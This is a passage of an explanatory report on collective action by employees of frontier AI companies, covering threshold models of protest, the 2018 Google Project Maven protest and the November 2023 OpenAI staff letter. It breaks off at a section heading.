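# Employee collective action inside frontier AI companies

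## How individual decisions to speak out add up

Employee collective action is when people at one company, or at rival companies in the same industry, act together to change what their employers do. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. The best-known early case at these companies was in 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme. Staff have since organised over military contracts, model safety, corporate restructuring, political influence and the speed of AI development. They have written open letters, appealed to courts and state officials, resigned, and recently begun to form unions.

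A company can ignore one objecting employee more easily than half of its research staff, so each person has a reason to wait for others to speak out first. Whether a protest grows or dies depends on how these individual decisions combine. Observers usually judge the result by the signing share, which is the number of current employees who signed divided by the number who could have signed. This figure is harder to interpret than it looks, whether as a measure of staff opinion or of the pressure on management.

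### What each form of action costs

Signing an open letter anonymously is the least risky form of dissent. Signers prove to the organisers that they work at the company, but the public sees only how many signed, so the main risk is a leak. A named signature exposes the signer to managers, colleagues and future employers. Organisers often let signers choose between the two. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who go public about risks after other channels have failed. About half of them withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

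Refusing a task is usually riskier than signing a petition or open letter, because it puts an identifiable person in open conflict with a manager. Employees who resign give up their salary, any shares they have not yet earned, and their influence inside the company. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's contrast between "exit", leaving an objectionable situation, and "voice", trying to change it. A resignation can combine the two if the person explains it in public. Fortune (2026) described a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

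A strike takes the most coordination, but each striker may face less risk than someone who refuses alone, because a company cannot easily dismiss a large part of its workforce. In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment and misconduct. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept their legal complaints out of court. In *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), an interview study of tech-worker organising, one participant argued that militant unionism is riskier but can win more.

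The ordering is rough because people's circumstances differ. Resigning may be easier for a researcher with a fortune in shares than signing a statement by name is for an engineer on a work visa.

### Why staff have leverage, and why they stay quiet

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that AI researchers "individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them to meet demand. Belfield makes the same point using labour economics, where bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side if there is no agreement, while avoiding or withstanding harm to oneself. AI companies depend on highly skilled people who are hard to replace, their products need constant maintenance, and many of them sell to the public, whose opinion staff can influence through the press. Pay reflects the scarcity of researchers. Schneier's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* cites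 a reported offer from Meta to a single researcher of $250 million over four years.

Staff also know things that outsiders do not, such as what a model did in testing or what a contract permits, so journalists and governments take their statements seriously. Some staff are also willing to quit. Belfield cites a small survey of UK tech workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers overall.

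The same privileges can also discourage employees from speaking out. Reis's *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) suggests that scholars of collective action have paid little attention to AI workers because they assumed that skilled, mobile workers with considerable autonomy had no incentive to resist. The assumption has some merit. Researchers receive much of their pay as shares that they earn over several years and forfeit if they leave early, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that some researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing. Employees waiting for a listing have a large financial incentive not to antagonize management before it happens.

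Confidentiality agreements silence others. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the thirteen signers of June 2024 wrote that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Immigration status also matters, because a foreign employee in the United States on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. Loyalty is another reason to stay quiet. The researcher in Fortune's account described Anthropic's staff as understanding the dangers well but believing that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Anyone who believes this will think that a protest that slows their own company helps a less responsible one.

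Employees' leverage may also be temporary. Axios reported that some researchers worry their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. In 2020, Belfield saw a growing supply of graduates as the main threat to that power. Automation would weaken it even if the supply of workers stayed fixed.

### How many a person needs to see, and how many a company needs to face

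People who ask "how many staff does it take?" are usually asking about two thresholds at once. A person's participation threshold is the number or share of colleagues they must see acting before they join in. The concession threshold, which varies by company and demand, is the level of staff action at which giving in harms the company less than holding out.

The number of employees who speak out does not by itself determine whether they succeed. Sixty per cent of a workforce might sign a letter, each signer reassured by the others, and still fail because management values the disputed contract more than the goodwill it is losing. A handful of people might win immediately if they alone can run a critical system. In one case from Belfield's survey, fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, in April 2018 over a research centre that they believed was developing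 autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The fifty were a negligible share of the world's AI researchers, but they had leverage because KAIST needed collaborators.

How many employees must speak out before a company concedes also depends on how much they are demanding. Meta employees who opposed an internal data-collection programme in 2026 had hundreds of sign-ups when one organiser told Tech Policy Press, for *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, that the next step was to reach thousands, enough to "actually change what the company is doing". By then Meta had already made a smaller concession, agreeing to let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. The two percentages that people quote most often in this context also relate to different goals, since 25% comes from work on how a minority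 overturns a convention inside a group and 3.5% from work on mass movements facing governments.

### Granovetter's threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter models how individual decisions combine when people choose between two options and the costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each. A person's threshold is the level of participation at which the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, act even if nobody else does. His main example is a riot, but he also lists strikes, and he expects teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it.

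In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter, because nobody would join after seeing only one person act. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

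The general rule needs one function. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x. If a share x has joined so far, then in the next round everyone with a threshold of x or less will have joined, which makes the new share F(x). The process stops when a round adds nobody, that is, when

x = F(x).

A cascade that starts from zero stops at the lowest share that satisfies this equation. It reaches the whole group only if, at every level short of full participation, the number of people whose thresholds are met exceeds the number already acting.

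### A letter at a company of 1,000

Suppose a letter circulates at a company with 1,000 employees, and everyone can see how many people have signed. The two versions of the workforce in the table differ only in 15 people, who need to see 20 signatures before they sign in version A and 60 in version B.

| Signatures a person must see first | Staff in version A | Staff in version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
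| 20 | 40 | 25 |
| 50 | 90 | 90 |
| 60 | 0 | 15 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 250 | 300 | 300 |
| Would never sign | 400 | 400 |

In version A, the 20 instigators sign, which brings in the 40 people who were waiting for 20 signatures. With 60 signatures, the 90 people who were waiting for 50 also sign, and the count rises to 150, then 300, then 600. It stops there because the remaining people would never sign, so F(0.6) = 0.6. In version B, the 20 instigators bring in only 25 others. The next group is waiting for 50 signatures, so signing stops at 45, a share of 4.5%, and F(0.045) = 0.045.

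In version B, 600 people would sign if enough others did, the same number as in version A, but a manager who saw 45 names would probably conclude that only a fringe supported the letter. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". This applies to large turnouts too. Half of the 600 signers in version A would not sign until 250 others had, so a company that treated all 600 as committed opponents would be wrong about many of them.

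The average threshold also does little to predict how many people will take part. Granovetter modelled 100 people with normally distributed thresholds around a mean of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the final number of participants gradually increases to around six, then jumps to nearly 100 just past that value. He also drew random crowds of 100 from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In 37% of draws the crowd has no instigator, and in another 14% it has one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1, so just over half of the crowds end with one participant or none. Two AI companies that hire from the same pool of people could therefore see very different protests by chance alone.

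Personal ties also affect whether someone joins. Granovetter considers a person who will join a crowd of 100 once they see half of it taking part. So far 48 people have joined, including 15 of this person's 20 friends. If friends count double, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Employees plausibly give more weight to signatures from their own team than to signatures from another office.

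Real people also behave less mechanically than the model assumes. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) begins with the extreme case of a group in which everyone wants to protest and would act after seeing one other person act, but nobody will go first. Macy and Evtushenko then gave each simulated person a small chance of acting too early or holding back too long. This randomness often restarted cascades that would otherwise have stalled, and more so in larger groups. In version B above, five impulsive signatures would raise the count from 45 to 50, and the total would then grow to about 600.

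A harder objection is that seeing more participants may make some people less likely to join. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on more than 1,200 university students before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march of 1 July. A week ahead, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought planned to. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of their classmates planned to go. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimate of the turnout and were then less likely to go, while those who had guessed too high lowered it and were more likely to go. A threshold model predicts the opposite. Some students may have left the protesting to others once the march looked big enough, or expected a larger march to draw a harsher crackdown.

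Cantoni and colleagues expect their result to hold in long-running movements where the authorities respect basic rights. They expect the threshold pattern to be stronger in one-off confrontations that will end in outright victory or defeat. Staff protest at AI companies has features of both. Letters now recur often enough that an employee can reasonably leave any one letter to colleagues, whereas an ultimatum to a board over a single weekend looks more like Granovetter's example of a crowd in a square.

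### Hidden opinions

Granovetter takes people's preferences as given and asks how they combine, while the economist Timur Kuran asked what happens when people misreport them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they state openly. Preference falsification is the gap between the two. In the model, people choosing what to say weigh the rewards and punishments for a public position against the discomfort of compromising their integrity. They ignore their effect on the outcome because one voice among so many is negligible. As the opposition's expected size grows, open dissent becomes safer and people with milder private objections start to speak.

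Kuran's diagrams show that calm can be deceptive. In one, nobody openly opposes the government. If people came to expect that more than 20% would oppose it, everyone would end up in opposition, and if they expected less than that, open dissent would fall back to zero. In a variant, a fifth of the population privately wants complete change, but nobody says so because each expects to be alone. Discontent can therefore rise for years without visible signs. Kuran's leading case is Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately expected the Shah to survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* extends the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their opposition misled even themselves about their chances.

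The theory is easy to overuse. Kuran would expect a resentful workforce to be silent, but contented people are silent too, and no outsider can tell them apart by looking. Big cascades are also rare, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020) uses simulations to test whether Kuran's model can account for that. The theory does justify caution about reading applause at a staff meeting as support.

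Kuran weights people by influence. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential minority can bring about a revolution. The equivalent at an AI company would give a chief scientist's signature more weight than a new recruit's. The signing share cannot reflect that difference because it counts every signature equally.

### Changing what colleagues expect of each other

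If people stay silent because they misjudge their colleagues, better information ought to help, but how they receive it also matters. The political scientist Michael Chwe bases his account on common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) gives the example of millions of people who would each march if a million others did. They may all stay at home or all march, and either outcome sustains itself. To switch from staying at home to marching, each person has to know about the march and know that the others know about it.

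Chwe reports an experiment in which Eric Arias tested an audio soap opera about violence against women in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. The attitudes of people who heard it alone at home on a CD player did not change significantly, but attitudes did change when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports a similar result from the laboratory. Participants chose between a certain profit from working alone and a larger one that they would receive only if a partner also chose to cooperate. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when each learned them privately. Some philosophers doubt that ordinary people ever have common knowledge in the strict sense, which requires endless levels of knowing what others know, and Sbardolini (2024) accepts that they do not.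 Even without it, the experiments suggest that public announcements affect people more than private ones. An organiser who sends 500 private messages may persuade 500 people, each of whom still thinks that few others agree.

A public list of names solves that problem, because every reader sees who has signed and knows that colleagues see it too. Senior names also suggest that signing is safe. Fortune (2026) reported that the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", about building the means to slow AI development if necessary, carried the names of Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A list is weakest at the start, when the few people on it are the most exposed.

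Verified anonymity makes it less risky to sign early. Organisers check that each signer works at the company, then publish a count. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that one such letter had over 450 signatures, all from verified current employees, with roughly half of the signers unnamed. Readers can trust the count without knowing who signed. But an anonymous signature can't show employees that a particular colleague has signed, so if Granovetter is right about the influence of friends, it will persuade fewer people than a named one.

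A conditional pledge is a promise that binds only once a stated number of others have made it, so nobody has to act first. Chwe describes a similar system for reporting sexual assault, Callisto, which forwards a survivor's evidence to the authorities only if another person submits evidence about the same perpetrator. In May 2026 *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, applied the idea to AI staff. Employees would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier company promised the same. They would sign with their real names, which the organisers would keep secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, a website would show a running total for each company without naming the company.

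In version B of the imaginary company, an ordinary letter stalls at 45 signatures. Suppose the organisers instead collect pledges to sign once 300 people have pledged. Anyone with a threshold of 250 or less can pledge safely, because they will only have to sign alongside at least 299 others. There are 600 such people, so the pledge takes effect. It also gives free riders a reason to join, because if they leave it to colleagues, the total may fall short and nothing will happen.

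All of this depends on trust in the organisers. The proposal concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to confirm that someone controls a work email address, and a leak before enough colleagues had joined would expose the people who had already promised to walk out. A public total can also discourage people from joining, since a count stuck at 12 shows everyone that support is weak. Requiring N people at every company also means that one reluctant workforce could block all the others.

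The proposal leaves N blank. Employees can judge only whether a given number would make them feel safe, not whether it would be enough to persuade their employers, which depends on how much a stoppage of that size would cost the companies.

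## 2018: Google staff and Project Maven

In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let its military contract for Project Maven expire, after about one employee in twenty had signed a letter against it and roughly a dozen had resigned. This gives a first estimate of how much employee protest it takes to win a concession. But other pressures were also pushing Google towards that decision, and the company later took back much of what it had conceded.

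### What Google had agreed to do

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its adoption of machine learning. Military drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so the project began with software to pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the Pentagon wanted to detect up to 38 categories of object automatically, and that the system could also track people as they came and went. The military had reportedly been using the system against the Islamic State since December 2017.

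Google won a share of the Project Maven work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. This kept Google's name out of public view, and the terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted executives debating whether to announce the deal. Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, warned that the news would get out anyway and that Google would do better to release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, called the subject "red meat to the media" and worried about stories that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Google ultimately did not announce the deal.

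Most staff outside the cloud division learned of the contract in late February 2018, five months after Google signed it, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron first reported the contract publicly in early March. Google replied that it was supplying TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. It added that the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

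### The protest

Google had long encouraged employees to challenge management, and it sometimes changed course in response. In 2015, employees and users persuaded the company to drop a ban on sexually explicit material on Blogger, its blogging service (Gizmodo, 2018). The dispute over Maven also began inside the company. Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google's cloud business, defended the project at a staff meeting and assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. She later hosted debates with speakers for and against it. BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, was willing to sell services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons, while other staff objected more broadly.

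In the same months, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of a network. Government agencies with sensitive data wanted it, and Google needed it to compete for parts of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion over ten years. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) gave two accounts of the outcome. In one, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers out and said the company would postpone the feature. In the other, the engineers got its scope reduced. Colleagues who shared their views called them the "Group of Nine" and treated them as heroes.

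On 4 April 2018 the dispute became a public campaign, when the press published an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed by about 3,000 employees. At the end of the letter, reproduced in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, the signers asked Google to cancel the project immediately, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They did not accept Greene's assurances, arguing that the military could easily put the technology to other uses once it had it. They also rejected Microsoft's and Amazon's participation as a justification. Much of the letter appealed to Google's interests. The signers warned that the contract would damage the brand, public trust and the company's ability to compete for talent.

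Google made a small concession within about ten days. Fortune (2018), citing the trade publication Defense One, reported that Greene had told staff she was sorry the company had signed the contract without ethical guidelines. She promised that Google would take on no more work of this kind until it had written some, but the company was still free to decide what they would permit.

By the middle of May about a dozen employees were resigning, in what Gizmodo described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Several wrote accounts of their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for potentially lethal work. Others were just as troubled by how the company had treated the objections, and said that executives had become less open and less interested in what staff thought. One decided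 to leave after realising that they could no longer recommend Google as a place to work.

Outside Google, more than 700 academics signed their own letter, and the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, started a petition that also called on Amazon and IBM to refuse Pentagon work. More than 700 Google employees had joined an online group called "Maven Conscientious Objectors", where they discussed how to protest. Some protesters were planning a public rally in San Francisco in July, to coincide with a Google conference.

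### What Google conceded

On 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that the contract would expire in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. The signers had asked Google to cancel immediately, but Google would work on the project for nine more months before ending it.

Accounts of the same meeting differ on whether Greene promised anything more. That afternoon, the organisers sent a celebratory email to more than 4,000 signers, telling them Google would not pursue similar contracts with the Defense Department. The Intercept (2018), citing several people who knew of the decision, reported that the company had not committed to turning down other military contracts involving AI.

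Six days later Google published its AI Principles, which set out seven objectives and ruled out four kinds of application: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

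This was narrower than the policy in the letter. The signers had objected to military surveillance as such, whereas Google ruled out only surveillance that broke accepted norms. The Principles might not have excluded Maven. Google had always said that the project was non-offensive and that it left decisions to human reviewers, so it could have argued that injuring people was not the software's main purpose.

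They may still have affected a much larger contract, JEDI. Fortune (2018) reported that Google withdrew from the competition in October 2018 because it was not sure that the work would fit its Principles and because it disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one supplier. Google had been unlikely to win even before the protests began, since it had less experience than its rivals with the systems that large agencies use and lacked some of the necessary security approvals. The Principles may have given it a respectable reason to leave a competition it expected to lose.

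### The signing share

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 85,050 employees on 31 March 2018 (Alphabet, 2018). The number of signers is less certain, because the petition stayed open and reporters relied on different sources. Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018), which carried a Reuters report, gives the highest count that looks reliable from the week Google decided not to renew the contract. Ben Tarnoff, a writer who interviewed one of the organisers soon afterwards, put the total a little higher.

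| Date of count | Signers | Reported by | Share of 85,050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2018 | about 3,000 | Global News | 3.5% |
| May 2018 | nearly 4,000 | Gizmodo | 4.7% |
| 2 June 2018 | more than 4,600 | Firstpost | 5.4% |
| After the decision | nearly 5,000 | Tarnoff | 5.9% |

Another version of the Reuters report, The Express Tribune's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees* (2018), gives 6,400 signers, probably a mistake for 4,600. Even 6,400 would have been only 7.5% of Alphabet's workforce. The table uses Alphabet's headcount, which includes people at its smaller companies outside Google, so the share of Google's own staff who signed was slightly higher than the table shows.

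So 5% is a fair estimate of the share of staff who signed the letter. Far fewer people took the riskier actions. The objectors' group included 0.8% of staff, the 13 resignations in the Reuters report amounted to 0.015%, and the Group of Nine made up 0.01%. (Tarnoff wrote of "dozens" of resignations, but reports from May and June 2018 agree on about a dozen.) None of these figures separates AI researchers or cloud engineers from other staff, so participation among the people whose work the Pentagon wanted could have been much higher or lower.

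### Why Google gave way

The number of signatures does not explain the timing. In May, when the petition had nearly 4,000 signatures and a dozen employees were leaving, Google was still defending the contract, and Gizmodo judged that the pressure had done little to change the company's position. By 1 June the petition had gained several hundred more signatures, which seems too few to have changed an executive's mind.

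Greene had told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept published emails in which Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending on the programme to reach $250 million a year. The New York Times also reported on internal emails that week. Greene announced the end of the contract the morning after The Intercept's story. Executives had probably been considering this for some time, since Pichai had told staff the week before that the new guidelines were nearly ready. The leak may have brought forward a decision that was already close.

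Leaks had also damaged relations between executives and staff. On 8 June Greene admitted in an internal email that she had given the wrong figure. She wrote that she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". Employees who had already complained about poor communication now had proof that management had misinformed them.

Greene said at the meeting that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been "terrible for the company", according to a Gizmodo account reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Belfield considers Google more exposed to such pressure than a firm like Palantir, which sells mainly to large clients. The influence of the press is hard to separate from that of the staff, because employees gave reporters much of their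 information, and the petition and resignations were a large part of the coverage.

Bloomberg's sources described the Group of Nine's refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests. The nine were influential, and their power probably came from their example rather than from scarce skills. The air gap was not technically very difficult, and Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. In Granovetter's terms, the nine were instigators. They had also picked a feature that Google needed for contracts far larger than Maven.

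In the general account, Belfield gives more weight to the scarcity of talent, alongside the AI community's coherent shared culture. Estimates of the number of specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so it is unclear how scarce they were. The evidence that Google acted out of concern for recruitment is indirect. The letter's signers raised that concern, as did the employee who could no longer recommend the company, but Greene did not mention hiring in her reported remarks. Alphabet had added about 11,000 employees in the year to March 2018 and could replace a dozen engineers without much trouble, but a company hiring at that rate has good reason to care what engineers elsewhere think of it.

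Giving up the contract also cost Google little revenue. Alphabet's revenue in the first quarter of 2018 was $31.1 billion, so the initial $15 million was about an hour's revenue, and the hoped-for $250 million a year would have been about 17 hours' worth. Google could let the 18-month contract expire rather than break it. Maven was valuable because of the later contracts it might lead to. Black described it as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, and it was speeding up the security approvals that Google needed for other government work. Dropping Maven made those contracts harder to win, but did not formally rule any of them out.

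By June the protest had already hurt Google's standing with the Pentagon. In April an unnamed senior defence official had called the company's internal disagreements "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. If the Pentagon was going to hesitate over Google anyway, executives had less to gain from resisting their own staff.

Belfield also treats the dispute as a game with veto players, who must all agree before anything can change. In his account, management and the government thought only the two of them had to agree, then discovered that employees also had a veto. This fits the recollection of Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who resigned in April and said that management did not seem to have expected so much controversy. But the employees' veto covered only their own company. Maven had several subcontractors, and a month after the story broke, the Pentagon gave the project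 another $100 million. The software Google supplied was also open source, so the military could have gone on using it without Google's help.

The Maven contract was small and close to its end, the public was paying attention, and executives had lost credibility with their staff. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to what it would take to stop a project that a company depended on.

### The November walkout

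The largest staff action at Google that year, the walkout of 1 November, was unrelated to military work. According to Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, it spread to fifty cities after the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of the Android operating system, a $90 million exit package despite allegations of sexual harassment against him. If all of the 20,000 or more participants had been employees, they would have made up 24% of Alphabet's March headcount. The true share was lower because some participants were contractors, whom Alphabet does not count as employees.

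The walkout therefore drew at least four times as many people as the Maven letter, although it exposed them more. It also helped win a narrower change, since Google could end forced arbitration without giving up any line of business.

### How long the result lasted

Some of the employees who had won the Maven dispute saw immediately that their victory might not last. In their email of 1 June, the organisers told signers that employees must not be "cut out of the process" of governing the AI Principles. The published principles gave staff no part in interpreting or enforcing them. In August, employees learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google was secretly developing, and wrote another open letter. Two employees, in an anonymous email quoted by Belfield, complained that relying on individual employees to organise against each new project was "unsustainable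 ethics whack-a-mole".

Google then made organising harder. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) quotes Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, as saying that the company responded by cracking down on internal communication. It closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, including one where staff had first heard about Maven. Lists and forums also let employees see how many colleagues shared their objections, so closing them makes it harder for people to tell whether enough others would take part for them to join too.

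Protest also became riskier. In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees who had been active in internal protests. The company accused them of breaking its data-security rules, and they accused it of punishing them for organising. On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, to demand that it cancel Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed 28 people, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2024), a partisan outlet that was campaigning for their reinstatement. At least 19 of the 28 had therefore not been arrested. When nine engineers refused an assignment in 2018, Google's top technical executive had heard their objections, though refusing an assignment does not disrupt an office as a sit-in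 does.

The written pledge lasted longest, but Google removed the commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing it. Belfield wrote in 2020 that activism had temporarily paused the relationship between the US military and technology companies, and had "perhaps lastingly complicated" it. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that Google had since won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. By then, more than 580 employees had signed a new letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work.

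Laura Nolan thought that staff had less influence by then because of layoffs, cost-cutting and companies' hopes that AI might replace some engineers. She also said that technology workers had never been well organised because their employers had usually treated them well.

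## November 2023: OpenAI staff threaten to leave

In November 2023 about 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Altman had his job back within five days of losing it. Roughly 5% of Google's staff had signed the letter over Maven, and the OpenAI signers also had far more powerful allies than the Maven protesters. OpenAI's executives, investors and main commercial partner all wanted Altman back, as did employees who hoped to sell their shares that winter.

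### The dismissal

A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had a duty to its mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to shareholders. On Friday 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman, telling the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

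Much of the board's reasoning emerged in the spring of 2026, when a court in Oakland, California, heard a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, another co-founder. Toner testified that no single event had led to the decision. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence and had given the board a 52-page document, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Most employees knew nothing of this in 2023, and the board did not tell them.

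Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned on the day of Altman's dismissal, followed by the director of research and two other researchers. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive but soon turned against the board's decision. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, she and other executives told the board at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return failed, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Dozens of employees then announced that they were leaving.

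### The letter and the count

It is unclear who drafted the staff letter. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it. If she was right, the letter was partly an investors' campaign, though the employees' signatures would still be genuine. The website AIChief identified Murati as the first person to sign.

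The signers demanded that every director resign, that new independent directors take over, and that Altman and Brockman return. They told the board that it was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", and complained that it had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signers as saying that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. They then said more firmly that they would do so imminently unless the board met their demands.

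The letter became public early on Monday 20 November, and reporters updated the number of signatures through the day. The percentages of staff below are based on a workforce of 770.

| Time on 20 November (US Eastern) | Signatures | Reported by | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the letter became public | 505 | Engadget | 66% |
| Later that morning | nearly 600 | Zahn | 78% |
| Mid-afternoon | over 700 | Engadget | 91% |
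| About 5:10 pm | about 734 | Martha | 95% |
| Time not given | over 737 | Maginative | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | The Irish Times | 97% |

The first and third counts come from Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, which relayed figures from other journalists. The others come from Zahn's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (2023); Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*; Martha's *Over 700 OpenAI Employees Threaten to Resign Unless Board Steps Down*; and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

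The commonly quoted 95% therefore dates from late afternoon. Other final counts range from 745 to just over 750, which is still about 97% of staff. Some early reports put the workforce at 700, which would raise the first share from 66% to 72%. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

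The share of employees who had signed rose from 66% to 97% in a day, partly because some were still asleep when the news broke. It broke before seven in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and an employee quoted in a report reposted by AIPressRoom said that more people were "signing as they wake up". The hourly figures therefore don't show how much of the rise was a cascade, in which employees waited to see what their colleagues did before signing.

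### Why the threat was credible

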